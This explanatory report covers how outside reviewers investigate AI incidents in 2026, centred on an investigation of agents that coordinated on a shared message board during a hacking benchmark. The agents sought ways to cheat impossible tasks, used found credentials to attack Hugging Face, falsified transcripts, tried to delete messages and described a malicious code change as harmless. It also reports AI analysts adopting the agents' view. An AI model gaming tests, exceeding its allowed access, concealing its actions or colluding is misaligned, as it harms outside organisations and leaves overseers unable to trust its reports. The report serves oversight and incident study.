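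The terms of access were in dispute in October 2026. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 14 October, METR set out its approach to risk assessment, asking developers to permit private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. In a private interview, an employee may be more willing to contradict the official account because no manager is listening.

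Anthropic published its update on independent evaluators the next day. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists Anthropic's four conditions for a good evaluator: expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Expertise includes being able to tell when a test has failed, for instance because the model only pretended to behave well.

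Anthropic doesn't give every evaluator all four. It has three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may redact |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Readers need to know an evaluator's tier before relying on its favourable review, because Anthropic could have stopped a first-tier evaluator from publishing an unfavourable one.

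The November reports don't show how well the narrower redaction rights at the higher tiers work. The acceleration study began before Anthropic announced its plan for embedded evaluators, and company co-founder Sam McCandlish called the two efforts separate, according to Scripps News. For that study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

### Grades of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed four *AI Assurance Levels* in January 2026 to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine more of the company's systems, procedures and risks.

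| Level | What it means | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice | Recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on company statements, a view of risk across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust than at level 2 | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

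Jurkovic and colleagues' October review was probably no higher than level 1, because they relied on Anthropic's own document. METR's November work had some features of level 2, but it dealt with one kind of risk rather than the whole company. Neither review could rule out that Anthropic had hidden something important.

Brundage and colleagues would also require auditors to disclose financial ties to the companies they audit, standardise their contracts so that companies cannot shop for lenient terms, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and industry. They call for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine, and for a separate body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, and could benefit from more auditing.

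Two of their recommendations matter especially for severe events. A serious incident should trigger a new review, without waiting for the next scheduled audit. An auditor's conclusion should also expire when the assumptions behind it no longer hold. For example, an audit that assumed a sealed test environment should lapse as soon as someone finds that the environment had an internet connection.

### How far the developer should take part

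Developers have to take part to some extent because they hold the records, and their engineers can often explain in minutes what an outsider might take days to work out. They can also correct factual errors, and Brundage and colleagues would give them structured opportunities to do so without allowing them undue influence over the conclusions.

The danger is *capture*, in which a reviewer comes to serve the interests of the company under review. This can happen without bribery or even a conscious decision. An evaluator whose influence depends on continued access has a reason to choose milder wording, and one who spends months in the company's offices may come to share its assumptions.

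METR has published criticism of Anthropic more than once, which is evidence against complete capture. But it did not accuse the company of posing a high catastrophic risk, either in its doubts about the February report or in its November finding on the threshold. Its independence would face a harder test if it concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to release.

A workable compromise could follow the NTSB's division of labour. The developer supplies facts and answers questions but does not vote on the labels or choose the reviewers. It submits corrections in writing, with evidence, and the reviewers publish a list of the changes they made in response. METR came close to this when it published both versions of its February review. If the developer refuses to supply a record, the reviewers name the missing record and treat the affected run as "unknown".

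### The investigation of Anthropic's incidents

On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) announced an agreement with METR. The agreement resembles an NTSB investigation more than a document review does, but Anthropic grants METR access to transcripts and employees, and no law requires it to continue.

Preparing for the planned review led Anthropic to the fourth incident before METR had reached any conclusion. In July, the company had used an AI agent to search for incidents because it wanted to disclose them quickly, and the search had missed some transcripts. An outside review can therefore improve the evidence just by requiring the company to organise its records.

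METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents by 8 November. On that date, The Indian Express described the acceleration study as separate from METR's probe of the hacking incidents. If the agreement's initial eight weeks began with the September announcement, they ended on 4 November. A four-day delay is too short to suggest a problem, and the organisations may have extended the term. A publication date fixed in advance would let outsiders tell a slow investigation from an obstructed one.

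### What laws and the White House accord require

Existing rules mostly require companies to report certain events, without requiring anyone else to check the reports. For example, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

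The definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer counts if it does so to evade the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but not during a test designed to elicit such deception. Anthropic's four intrusions injured nobody, so they probably fall outside the definition even though real companies lost control of their data. The law also requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but does not require them to use any.

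New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to regulators. Neither duty requires a second party to label each event independently.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it. A signatory could have an auditor check its procedures once a year without asking anyone to examine a particular intrusion. Mother Jones reported in November that requirements for independent audits were still being developed, and that companies still decided whether to give organisations such as METR access.

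## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, though no law required it to. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and how far readers can trust the evidence. It explains the researchers' methods in enough detail to make the investigation a useful test of what outside review can do.

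### The incident

On 7 July, OpenAI began hacking tests using ExploitGym, a capture-the-flag benchmark in which an agent must break into each piece of software through one specified flaw. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets that let them run for days. An estimated 30% to 40% of the targets could not be broken into through the specified flaw.

The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they all installed software from the same internal store. On 8 July some of them discovered they could leave messages there, and roughly 1,200 agents eventually used the main message board. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They believed the scoring software would check their transcripts for cheating, but OpenAI's version had no such check.

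An agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet on 10 July. The next day, about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face's systems. Many of them stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and the company locked out the rest on 13 July.

The investigation changed the public account of the motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* had reported, based on OpenAI's first disclosure, that the agents broke in to steal the test's answers. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate their flags within hours of setting up the board, and that they mainly wanted clues about how the scorer worked. A developer who believed the first account might guard the answers more closely, which would have done little to stop this attack.

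### The terms

OpenAI, METR and Redwood agreed on seven questions on 29 July:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did different copies of the models work together?
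7. Did the design of the test contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the investigation to include the question about the test's design. It also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI says an agent first gained administrator access to the software store on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Nearly all the records came from 7 July or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the scope as that final week.

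The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days, in three visits. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits to run OpenAI's models. They could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It allowed them to publish only thirty verbatim quotations from the models' reasoning, while their private report contained more than 100. They said in their redaction statement that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the text.

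METR had obtained better terms earlier in the year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed several companies. Those companies had no right to approve the industry-level publication.

Two organisations took part, but the three researchers worked as one team and wrote one report, so readers have no separate verdicts to compare. Wijk and colleagues disclose in METR's edition that Greenblatt was contracting with METR for the work. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, was not an independent second opinion, because the company had drawn partly on the three researchers' findings.

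### Checking whether the evidence was complete

The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI gave them about 200 further transcripts and the board's full record of 1.2 million entries. The record arrived late on the last day of their first visit. Most of the entries were fragments of files that agents had split up to send, so the record held only a little over 70,000 messages and files.

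OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. Such a search is a sensible way to find important events quickly, but it can miss agents that helped prepare the intrusion or declined to join it. It also doesn't show how many relevant transcripts it missed.

To check whether any transcripts were missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. If the agent was not in the set, at least one relevant transcript was missing. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators found the writers of only three. With so few messages, the true share of attack messages whose writers were in the set could have been anywhere from about 7% to 45%, but even at 45%, most of the activity was missing.

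OpenAI repeated the test with 2,000 random messages. About 300 clearly concerned the attack, and the company traced 25% of these to an author in the set. After allowing for authors the search had missed, it estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule. It searched the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the main board's name and supplied the 1,196 that contained it. This rule was easier for the investigators to check and did not depend on anyone's view of which events mattered. The investigators then repeated the tracing test with 100 messages.

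| | First and second visits | Third visit |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | About 285 | About 1,300, including the earlier ones |
| How OpenAI chose them | Signs of the intrusion | Mentions of the message board |
| Messages traced to an agent | 25% of about 300, all concerning the attack | 99 of 100 |
| Estimated share of activity covered | About 30% | A little over 90% |

Of the 99 messages in the final test, the investigators found the exact action that produced 93 and the likely author of the other six. They concluded that agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board. The sample alone doesn't quite support "well over", because one miss in 100 is also compatible with a true share of about 95%. Coverage of the activity itself was lower because many transcripts had gaps. The test environment sometimes reset and erased an agent's recent steps, and some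 transcripts ended too early.

A sample of messages from one board would miss agents that communicated only elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the software store. This estimate was consistent with the investigators' understanding, but they did not check it carefully. They also found agents that tried to delete messages, but none that succeeded.

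Other reviewers could use the same test whenever two records of the same events exist and neither was derived from the other. Anthropic, which missed a batch of transcripts in July 2026, might have noticed the gap by picking random entries from a separate record of its test machines' activity and looking for the matching transcripts.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which the investigators needed to work out which agent discovered what first. They estimated the missing times from moments when an agent looked up the date. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times, one by one, and tried to recover each from the others. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, although the worst was off by about nine hours.

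### What each visit changed

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. When it ended, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they asked OpenAI for broader data, but said they would go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the quicker option of going ahead without the data, but invited the investigators back.

During the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators scanned all 285 transcripts and learned more about how the agents had justified the attack. Agents had recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the others on the board. The investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. They submitted a new draft warning that most of the relevant activity might be missing, and OpenAI's larger count confirmed this.

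On their third visit, on 15 and 16 August, the investigators learned that "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages, was an agent's name. They had taken it for a stage in a joint project. The name usually referred to a coordinator that, while active, had given out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. With nearly complete transcripts, the investigators could trace messages from writer to reader and put the main projects in order. They also learned that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

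A report based only on the planned two days would have lacked all of this. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the work, but it could have declined. A future agreement could tie the length of an investigation to the completeness test, for example by giving reviewers more data and time until they can trace at least 90% of a random sample.

### AI analysts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). A person reading at normal speed would need about 100 hours to read two million tokens, so 1,300 transcripts of that length would take about 65 years of full-time work.

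The investigators therefore had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They ran twelve scans across the whole set, each for one kind of behaviour. For each stretch of transcript, the model picked out relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI analysts followed up on the most striking passages and wrote summaries. One scan, for agents that had tried to warn a human about the attack or the cheating, found none, though three to six had briefly considered it.

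The analysts produced well over a thousand pages, more than three people could check. The investigators read selected passages themselves, but for three of the twelve scans they had no time to use much of the final output. They caught some serious errors late. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code and described it as something harmless. The analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst reviewed the case and suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After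 OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the incident. About 5% of the agents were copies of it, and the rest were copies of an unreleased model that OpenAI calls its highly persistent internal model. Wijk and colleagues did not notice the analysts lying to them, but said they might have missed it. They were especially concerned that reading so many messages about collusion could encourage an analyst to collude too.

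Using another company's model would reduce that concern, but that model might still be credulous, as Anthropic's offline monitor was. As with detectors, investigators could compare readings made with and without the agents' reasoning, and plant known cases to measure the analysts' errors.

Faulty analysis is a greater risk for some findings than for others. Other people could recount the messages from the record, and a person can check a traced message by looking at the action that produced it. The claims about motives depend much more on which passages the analysts selected and how they explained them. The investigators believed that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but that nobody could have done the work in the time available without AI.

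### What the investigation left out

On 28 July, the day before the terms were agreed, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. It set out the questions a thorough investigation should answer and the access it might require. According to The Decoder, the proposal was much broader than the work METR then did at OpenAI.

| METR's July proposal | The August investigation |
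|---|---|
| Establish which models took part, how they reasoned, and whether they concealed their actions or worked together | Covered |
| Ask whether the incident was part of a wider pattern | Left out |
| Ask whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances | Left out |
| Trace the behaviour to its causes in training, and judge whether the planned remedies would address them | Left out |
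| Run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Examine complete transcripts | Nearly complete for 7 to 13 July |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Left out |
| Take weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days at OpenAI, four weeks from agreement to publication |

METR had also proposed narrower investigations that could establish basic facts sooner, and the August work fits that description.

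The investigators had no access to the main model, which seriously limited their work. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could not rerun the situation with one detail changed, as Anthropic and AISI did after their incidents. In their answer about the test's design, for example, they explained how impossible tasks had pushed agents to look for ways to cheat, which led many of them to the message board. That account is plausible and fits the transcripts, but testing it directly would require giving the same model only solvable tasks and seeing whether it still joined an attack.

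One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in some situations, which could also explain why they followed requests from the board. This possibility was outside the investigation's scope.

The dates chosen for the investigation excluded some of the most awkward questions for OpenAI. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that by 26 May a team at the company had noticed models reaching the internet. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the software store caused an outage, and a security investigation followed. OpenAI replaced the store on 6 July, which erased the messages, and approved new experiments on 7 July. About a day later, agents were communicating through the new store.

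The outside investigators could include these July events in their timeline, but they could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. They saw only one transcript from before the store was replaced, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they had missed no critical steps in between. The agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's systems, after 13 July, was also out of scope. OpenAI made a significant admission in its own report, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but no outsider had examined whether the company should have restarted the tests.

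### The critics and the investigators' defence

Most critics objected to OpenAI's terms more than to the investigators' findings. The Indian Express wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms and that the full story might still be unknown. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version posted on the online forum LessWrong, called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow. The reader also argued that using a participating model as the analyst would fail catastrophically if AI systems were really conspiring, which is when an investigation would matter most.

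Another commenter said that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could respond to unwelcome findings by withdrawing free computing or not inviting the researchers back. The commenter praised the researchers' work but wanted a neutral investigator with the access and editorial freedom of the NTSB, required by law if companies would not agree to it.

Wijk and colleagues partly confirm this concern. They write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These considerations affected judgement calls they made while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

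They still stand by their substantive conclusions. They deserve credit for their candour, but without a published list of changes, readers can't tell which passages would have been different.

A third commenter argued that the investigators should have publicly withdrawn once they learned that agents had been coordinating before the period they could study. The reply was that root causes were outside the agreed scope, and that the report said so. The objection has some merit because the agents' behaviour in July may have come from training that the investigators could not examine. But the investigators obtained the transcript of the agent that founded the main July board, so they could study how that board began. If they had withdrawn early, the public would also have missed everything the investigators learned in August.

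The investigators defend their work by emphasising how much OpenAI gave them during a busy period. It shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, made staff available and raised the limit on their use of its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. They think bringing outsiders in early is very valuable and call the exercise an excellent precedent.

The outside investigation certainly improved on OpenAI's account alone. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the company's report, criticizes the report for containing essentially none of the models' own reasoning. The outside investigators published thirty passages of that reasoning and corrected the first explanation of the motive. They also gave OpenAI a reason to assemble a nearly complete set of transcripts.

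The investigators kept their access to OpenAI after the report. In October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee found several new weaknesses. This suggests that OpenAI did not punish the investigators for their August findings. It also shows that they had future access to lose when they were deciding how to word those findings.

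### What reviewers could have labelled blind

Blinding the whole investigation would have been nearly impossible. The researchers worked in OpenAI's offices, interviewed its staff and had to report which models took part, and the attack had already been in the news. They also needed the context that blinding removes, since a message on the board often made little sense without the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read it.

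Some narrower questions could still have gone to blinded reviewers:

- Did this agent take part in the attack?
- Did it recognise that the attack was out of bounds?
- Was it trying to deceive a person, or only the scoring software?
- Did it consider warning a human?

Reviewers could answer these questions from selected passages without knowing the model's name or the AI analyst's verdict. Mixing passages from both models would also make comparing them fairer, although style might reveal which model wrote a passage. The proposed change to Hugging Face's code would have suited this kind of review. Two people could have judged the change from the agent's actions, the description it wrote and the permissions it had, without seeing either analyst's summary.

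The labels would need written definitions first, because estimates can vary widely depending on what is counted. The main scan found that at least 20% of agents had expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scorer, were around 50%.

Blinded labels could also correct the count of agents that joined the attack. The AI scan identified about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board. Suppose reviewers examined a random 50 of these and 50 of the other 500, without knowing which were which. If they confirmed 45 from the first group and found five attackers in the second, the corrected total would be:

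700 × 45/50 + 500 × 5/50 = 680

The 95% interval would run from about 610 to 750, which is narrow enough to confirm that hundreds of agents took part. The estimate would also no longer depend on trusting a model that had been one of the attackers.

The hard part is choosing what the reviewers read. They could not read 100 transcripts of this length, and an AI analyst that picked passages for them could leave out the evidence against an agent before any person saw it. A safer packet would contain every message the agent posted, its actions from a few randomly chosen periods, and any passages the analyst flagged. Reviewers might still miss an agent that attacked briefly and never wrote about it on the board.

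## When each kind of review is feasible

Nobody could have blinded the whole Hugging Face investigation, and six days was too little time for many of the questions. A developer that compares two versions of a model has a much easier job. Whether a review is feasible depends on five conditions:

- There are enough similar events for reviewers to apply one rule many times.
- Reviewers can judge the evidence without learning which model produced it.
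- The decision can wait until they finish.
- Enough qualified people have permission to see the material.
- The developer will release the records.

Extra reviewers can make up for a lack of time, and reruns can supply more events, but nothing can replace records that the developer has lost or won't hand over.

Developers often release only part of their records. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations whose staff would examine its models and safeguards: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors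 can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the terms. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. METR's planned access includes sampling the records of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. The right to sample is especially useful for checking whether the developer left anything out of the records it selected.

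Time is often short too. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release, and often share one connection with a usage cap. Apollo wants outsiders to start earlier, by assessing the training run while it is under way. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises the proposal and notes that this would not delay a release.

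### What the reading costs

Suppose a reviewer needs two hours for each packet in the invented example.

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Two reviewers label 40 flagged runs | 160 |
| A third reviewer labels the 8 disputed runs | 16 |
| One person reads the specimen protocol's 200 unflagged runs | 400 |
| One person reads 1,238 unflagged runs, to rule out three or more misses | 2,476 |

Labelling the flagged runs takes 176 hours in all. The first two reviewers could finish in two working weeks, and the third would need two more days. The developer would need five reviewers to finish within one week.

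Reading 63% of the unflagged runs would take one person more than a year. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, or roughly 4,000 hours. This reading alone would take about 60% of those hours, and the team has other work to do.

A developer with 800 hours for the unflagged runs could have two people read the same 200 runs or have each read a different 200. Reading different runs is better for estimating how many severe events the detector missed. If each reader recognises 80% of severe events and nobody finds one, the detector could still have missed up to about 16 events when 400 runs are read once, compared with about 28 when 200 runs are read twice. Any run that looks severe can then go to a second reader. The flagged runs still need two readers from the start because the comparison depends on their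 labels.

Two hours is also optimistic for long runs. A reviewer working at the reading speed assumed for OpenAI's transcripts would read about 40,000 tokens in that time, and many of those transcripts were millions of tokens long. Someone would have to choose what to include in the packet, which takes time and can introduce errors.

### Five situations

| Situation | What can be blinded | Who can take part | What must be given up | Best remaining design |
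|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of two versions | Version, detector's verdict, other votes | Anyone trained in the rule, inside or outside the company | An explanation of the cause | Registered protocol with two blinded reviewers per flagged run |
| Judging whether a model crossed a capability threshold | The developer's conclusion; grades on individual tasks | Outside teams with deep access | A failure rate; often much of the public evidence | Separate written verdicts from the same evidence |
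| A single incident already public | Narrow questions about selected passages | Outside investigators, with the companies involved as witnesses | Blinding of the whole case; an estimate of frequency | Investigation with a few blinded labels |
| An incident still under way | Almost nothing | Whoever controls the machines, and the organisations affected | Reliable labels and causes, for now | Containment, with records saved for a later review |
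| Tests with dangerous biological or cyber material | Version and developer | A few specialists with clearance | A broad panel and most public evidence | Cleared and uncleared reviewers answer different questions |

**Comparing two versions** of a model comes closest to a clinical trial, and it is easiest when the behaviour is common. MINT Research describes a test in which Apollo compared versions of an OpenAI model from different stages of training. In one scenario, a late version sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 87% of the time, and an earlier version did so 40% of the time. About 20 runs of each would usually reveal a gap that wide, so two blinded reviewers could establish whether the versions differ in a couple of weeks. Comparing versions on severe failures that occur in a few runs per thousand takes thousands of runs, and then the method of detecting failures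 matters as much as the reviewers.

**A capability threshold.** Reviewers make one judgement about one well-known model, so little can be hidden from them except the developer's own answer. METR's spring review of Anthropic's automated-research section did not hide it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers' evidence included the developer's report, a draft of an internal review of it and answers to more than two dozen questions. A developer could instead send the test results and the wording of the threshold first, and its argument only after the reviewers had recorded a verdict.

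Blinding can also improve the evidence. METR objected to the framing, coarse questions, and small sample of Anthropic's staff survey. An outsider could run such a survey without telling employees which answers would trigger the threshold, though employees who know the policy well might still guess.

The Frontier Model Forum separates judging whether a model has crossed a threshold from later judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Reviewers should record the two judgements separately, since a company that is confident in its safeguards may be tempted to play down the fact that its model crossed the threshold. Readers should be told if the outside teams disagree. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to use several evaluators and let them publish how their conclusions differ.

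After a public incident, investigators have to decide who provides evidence and who judges it. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, the contractor in Anthropic's July incidents. In one OpenAI test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real one. OpenAI based part of its account on Irregular's own investigation. Irregular knows its systems best, but it also misconfigured them, so somebody else should judge what went wrong and who was responsible.

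Blinded reviewers can still help with narrow questions. For example, they could judge whether the model had any sign that the website was real, using only its instructions and what it saw before the break-in.

**Dangerous material.** The facts that need protecting are often different from the facts that could bias a reviewer. A packet can hide the model's name and still contain instructions for making a pathogen. One remedy is to have reviewers without clearance judge whether the model refused or contacted a forbidden server, while two cleared specialists judge whether its answer would help someone cause harm. SecureBio, for instance, had published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report before it took on the August chapter on chemical and biological weapons, according to a Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia.

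Technology can keep the test questions secret from the developer too. In August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. This hid the questions from Google and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from AVERI. According to MINT Research, both sides had to approve the code before the test ran. AVERI then decrypted and graded the answers.

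The organisers called this "double-blind", but AVERI knew which model it was testing, so the method protects secrets but does not remove reviewers' expectations. It also required some trust in Google, because AVERI could not inspect all the code and Google's own services signed the report used to verify the enclave. The computing overhead was under 5%, and most of the cost was in legal agreements and code review. The pilot showed that the method works, but Google and AVERI published no safety score, so the public learned nothing about the model from it.

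### When the incident is still under way

In an emergency, the people in charge should contain the system, preserve the records and publish the facts they have established, and leave labelling and investigation until afterwards.

In a security update in August, METR (2026) described two attacks on its own systems. Outside hackers carried them out, not models under test, but METR's response followed much the same order. In the first attack, in March, someone stole a key to public AI models and used about $600,000 worth of free credits over three weeks. METR traced the theft to a computer that a researcher had put online. It cut off the researcher's access, stopped the machine and made a full copy of it, and copied the researcher's laptop before wiping it. It also told the AI company concerned. Calif, its security consultant, then checked the findings, and METR published its account months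 later.

An AI evaluator should save the transcripts, network logs, prompts, settings and the model itself before cleaning up, so that investigators can rerun the incident in isolation. Cleaning up first destroys evidence, as happened when OpenAI replaced its software store in July.

The first public statement should cover what the model did, which systems it reached, whether it has stopped and whom the company has warned. Claims about motive, cause and severity can wait, since early explanations often change, as they did in the Hugging Face case. The company should tell the affected organisations before it tells the public.

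Publishing early makes blinding harder, but if a company already has reviewers ready, they can label a first packet while others prepare the announcement. Victims and the public should not have to wait for the reviewers.

### Who may act before the verdict

Whoever is watching a run should be able to stop it without asking a committee. The contractor that hosts the test and an outside organisation that finds a model in its systems need the same power. An outside evaluator who doesn't control the machines can only raise an alarm, so the agreement should specify who must respond and how quickly.

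Stopping needs only weak evidence because a needless pause usually costs much less than a real intrusion. Suppose a pause costs $50,000 and an intrusion left to continue would cost $1 million. If pausing would prevent the whole loss, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the intrusion is real exceeds

50,000 / 1,000,000 = 5%.

A public finding of fault needs much stronger evidence. Once the system has stopped, a few weeks' delay does little further damage, but a wrong finding can harm an innocent company and send engineers to fix the wrong problem. If a wrong finding does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, reviewers should publish a finding only when the evidence makes fault at least 90% likely.

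With a threshold as low as 5%, many pauses will prove unnecessary. Reviewers should therefore not treat a pause as evidence, and the packet should omit it where possible. Companies may also pause sooner if a pause isn't treated as an admission of fault. According to a person Semafor spoke to, Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them, even though the company says it has no "current open issues".

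METR's second incident shows why restarting should need stronger evidence than stopping. In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. It switched off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. A few days later, it restored one service without noticing a bug in it that exposed unpublished data. The hackers did not return to that service, and an independent security researcher eventually reported the bug.

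The person who approves a restart should know what went wrong and should not be responsible for the project's deadline. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that OpenAI's nonprofit parent must answer for how quickly the company resumed training and testing the same models after partial fixes. The group is a critic of OpenAI, but its point about authority is sound because a product team under pressure has a reason to call a partial fix sufficient.

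### Too few reviewers

Complaints about a shortage of evaluators predate the incidents of 2026. NTIA, a US government agency, reported in *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024) that respondents to its consultation thought the workforce for evaluating AI systems was inadequate, as were funding and access to data and computing power. The agency favoured more federal support for independent auditing.

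CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that by October 2026, AI companies were turning to a handful of small groups, most of them nonprofits. Funding has grown for at least the best known of these, METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Experienced people may be harder to find than money. None of these sources gives the number of qualified reviewers, so the size of the shortage is uncertain.

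Demand for independent audits is likely to grow. MINT Research reports that an Illinois law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission them starting in January 2028.

The shortage especially weakens multi-party review. METR has staff inside Anthropic, is one of OpenAI's four assessors and took part in the Hugging Face investigation. If two companies both choose METR as their outside reviewer, the public gets only one organisation's judgement. Using METR for the investigation and less specialised reviewers for the labels would spread the work, because people can learn to apply a written rule much faster than they can learn to reconstruct an attack.

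Employees can also be reluctant to talk. CNBC reports that OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed the criticism, but the dispute alone could make other employees more cautious.

### Keeping the records safe

Outside reviewers of a serious failure often hold the information that developers guard most closely. METR sorts its data into four levels. The third includes reasoning that developers hide from users and results from private models, and the fourth includes training methods and internal incidents. An outside review of a severe event could easily require data from both levels.

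METR keeps these levels behind information barriers and holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means an auditor has checked the design of its security controls at one point in time. In the May incident, the exposed database should have contained only data from less sensitive models, but it also held some third-level data by mistake. METR believes the attackers never reached those data. Sorting files carefully therefore matters as much as keeping intruders out. METR has since separated its public services from its internal systems and hired a security lead.

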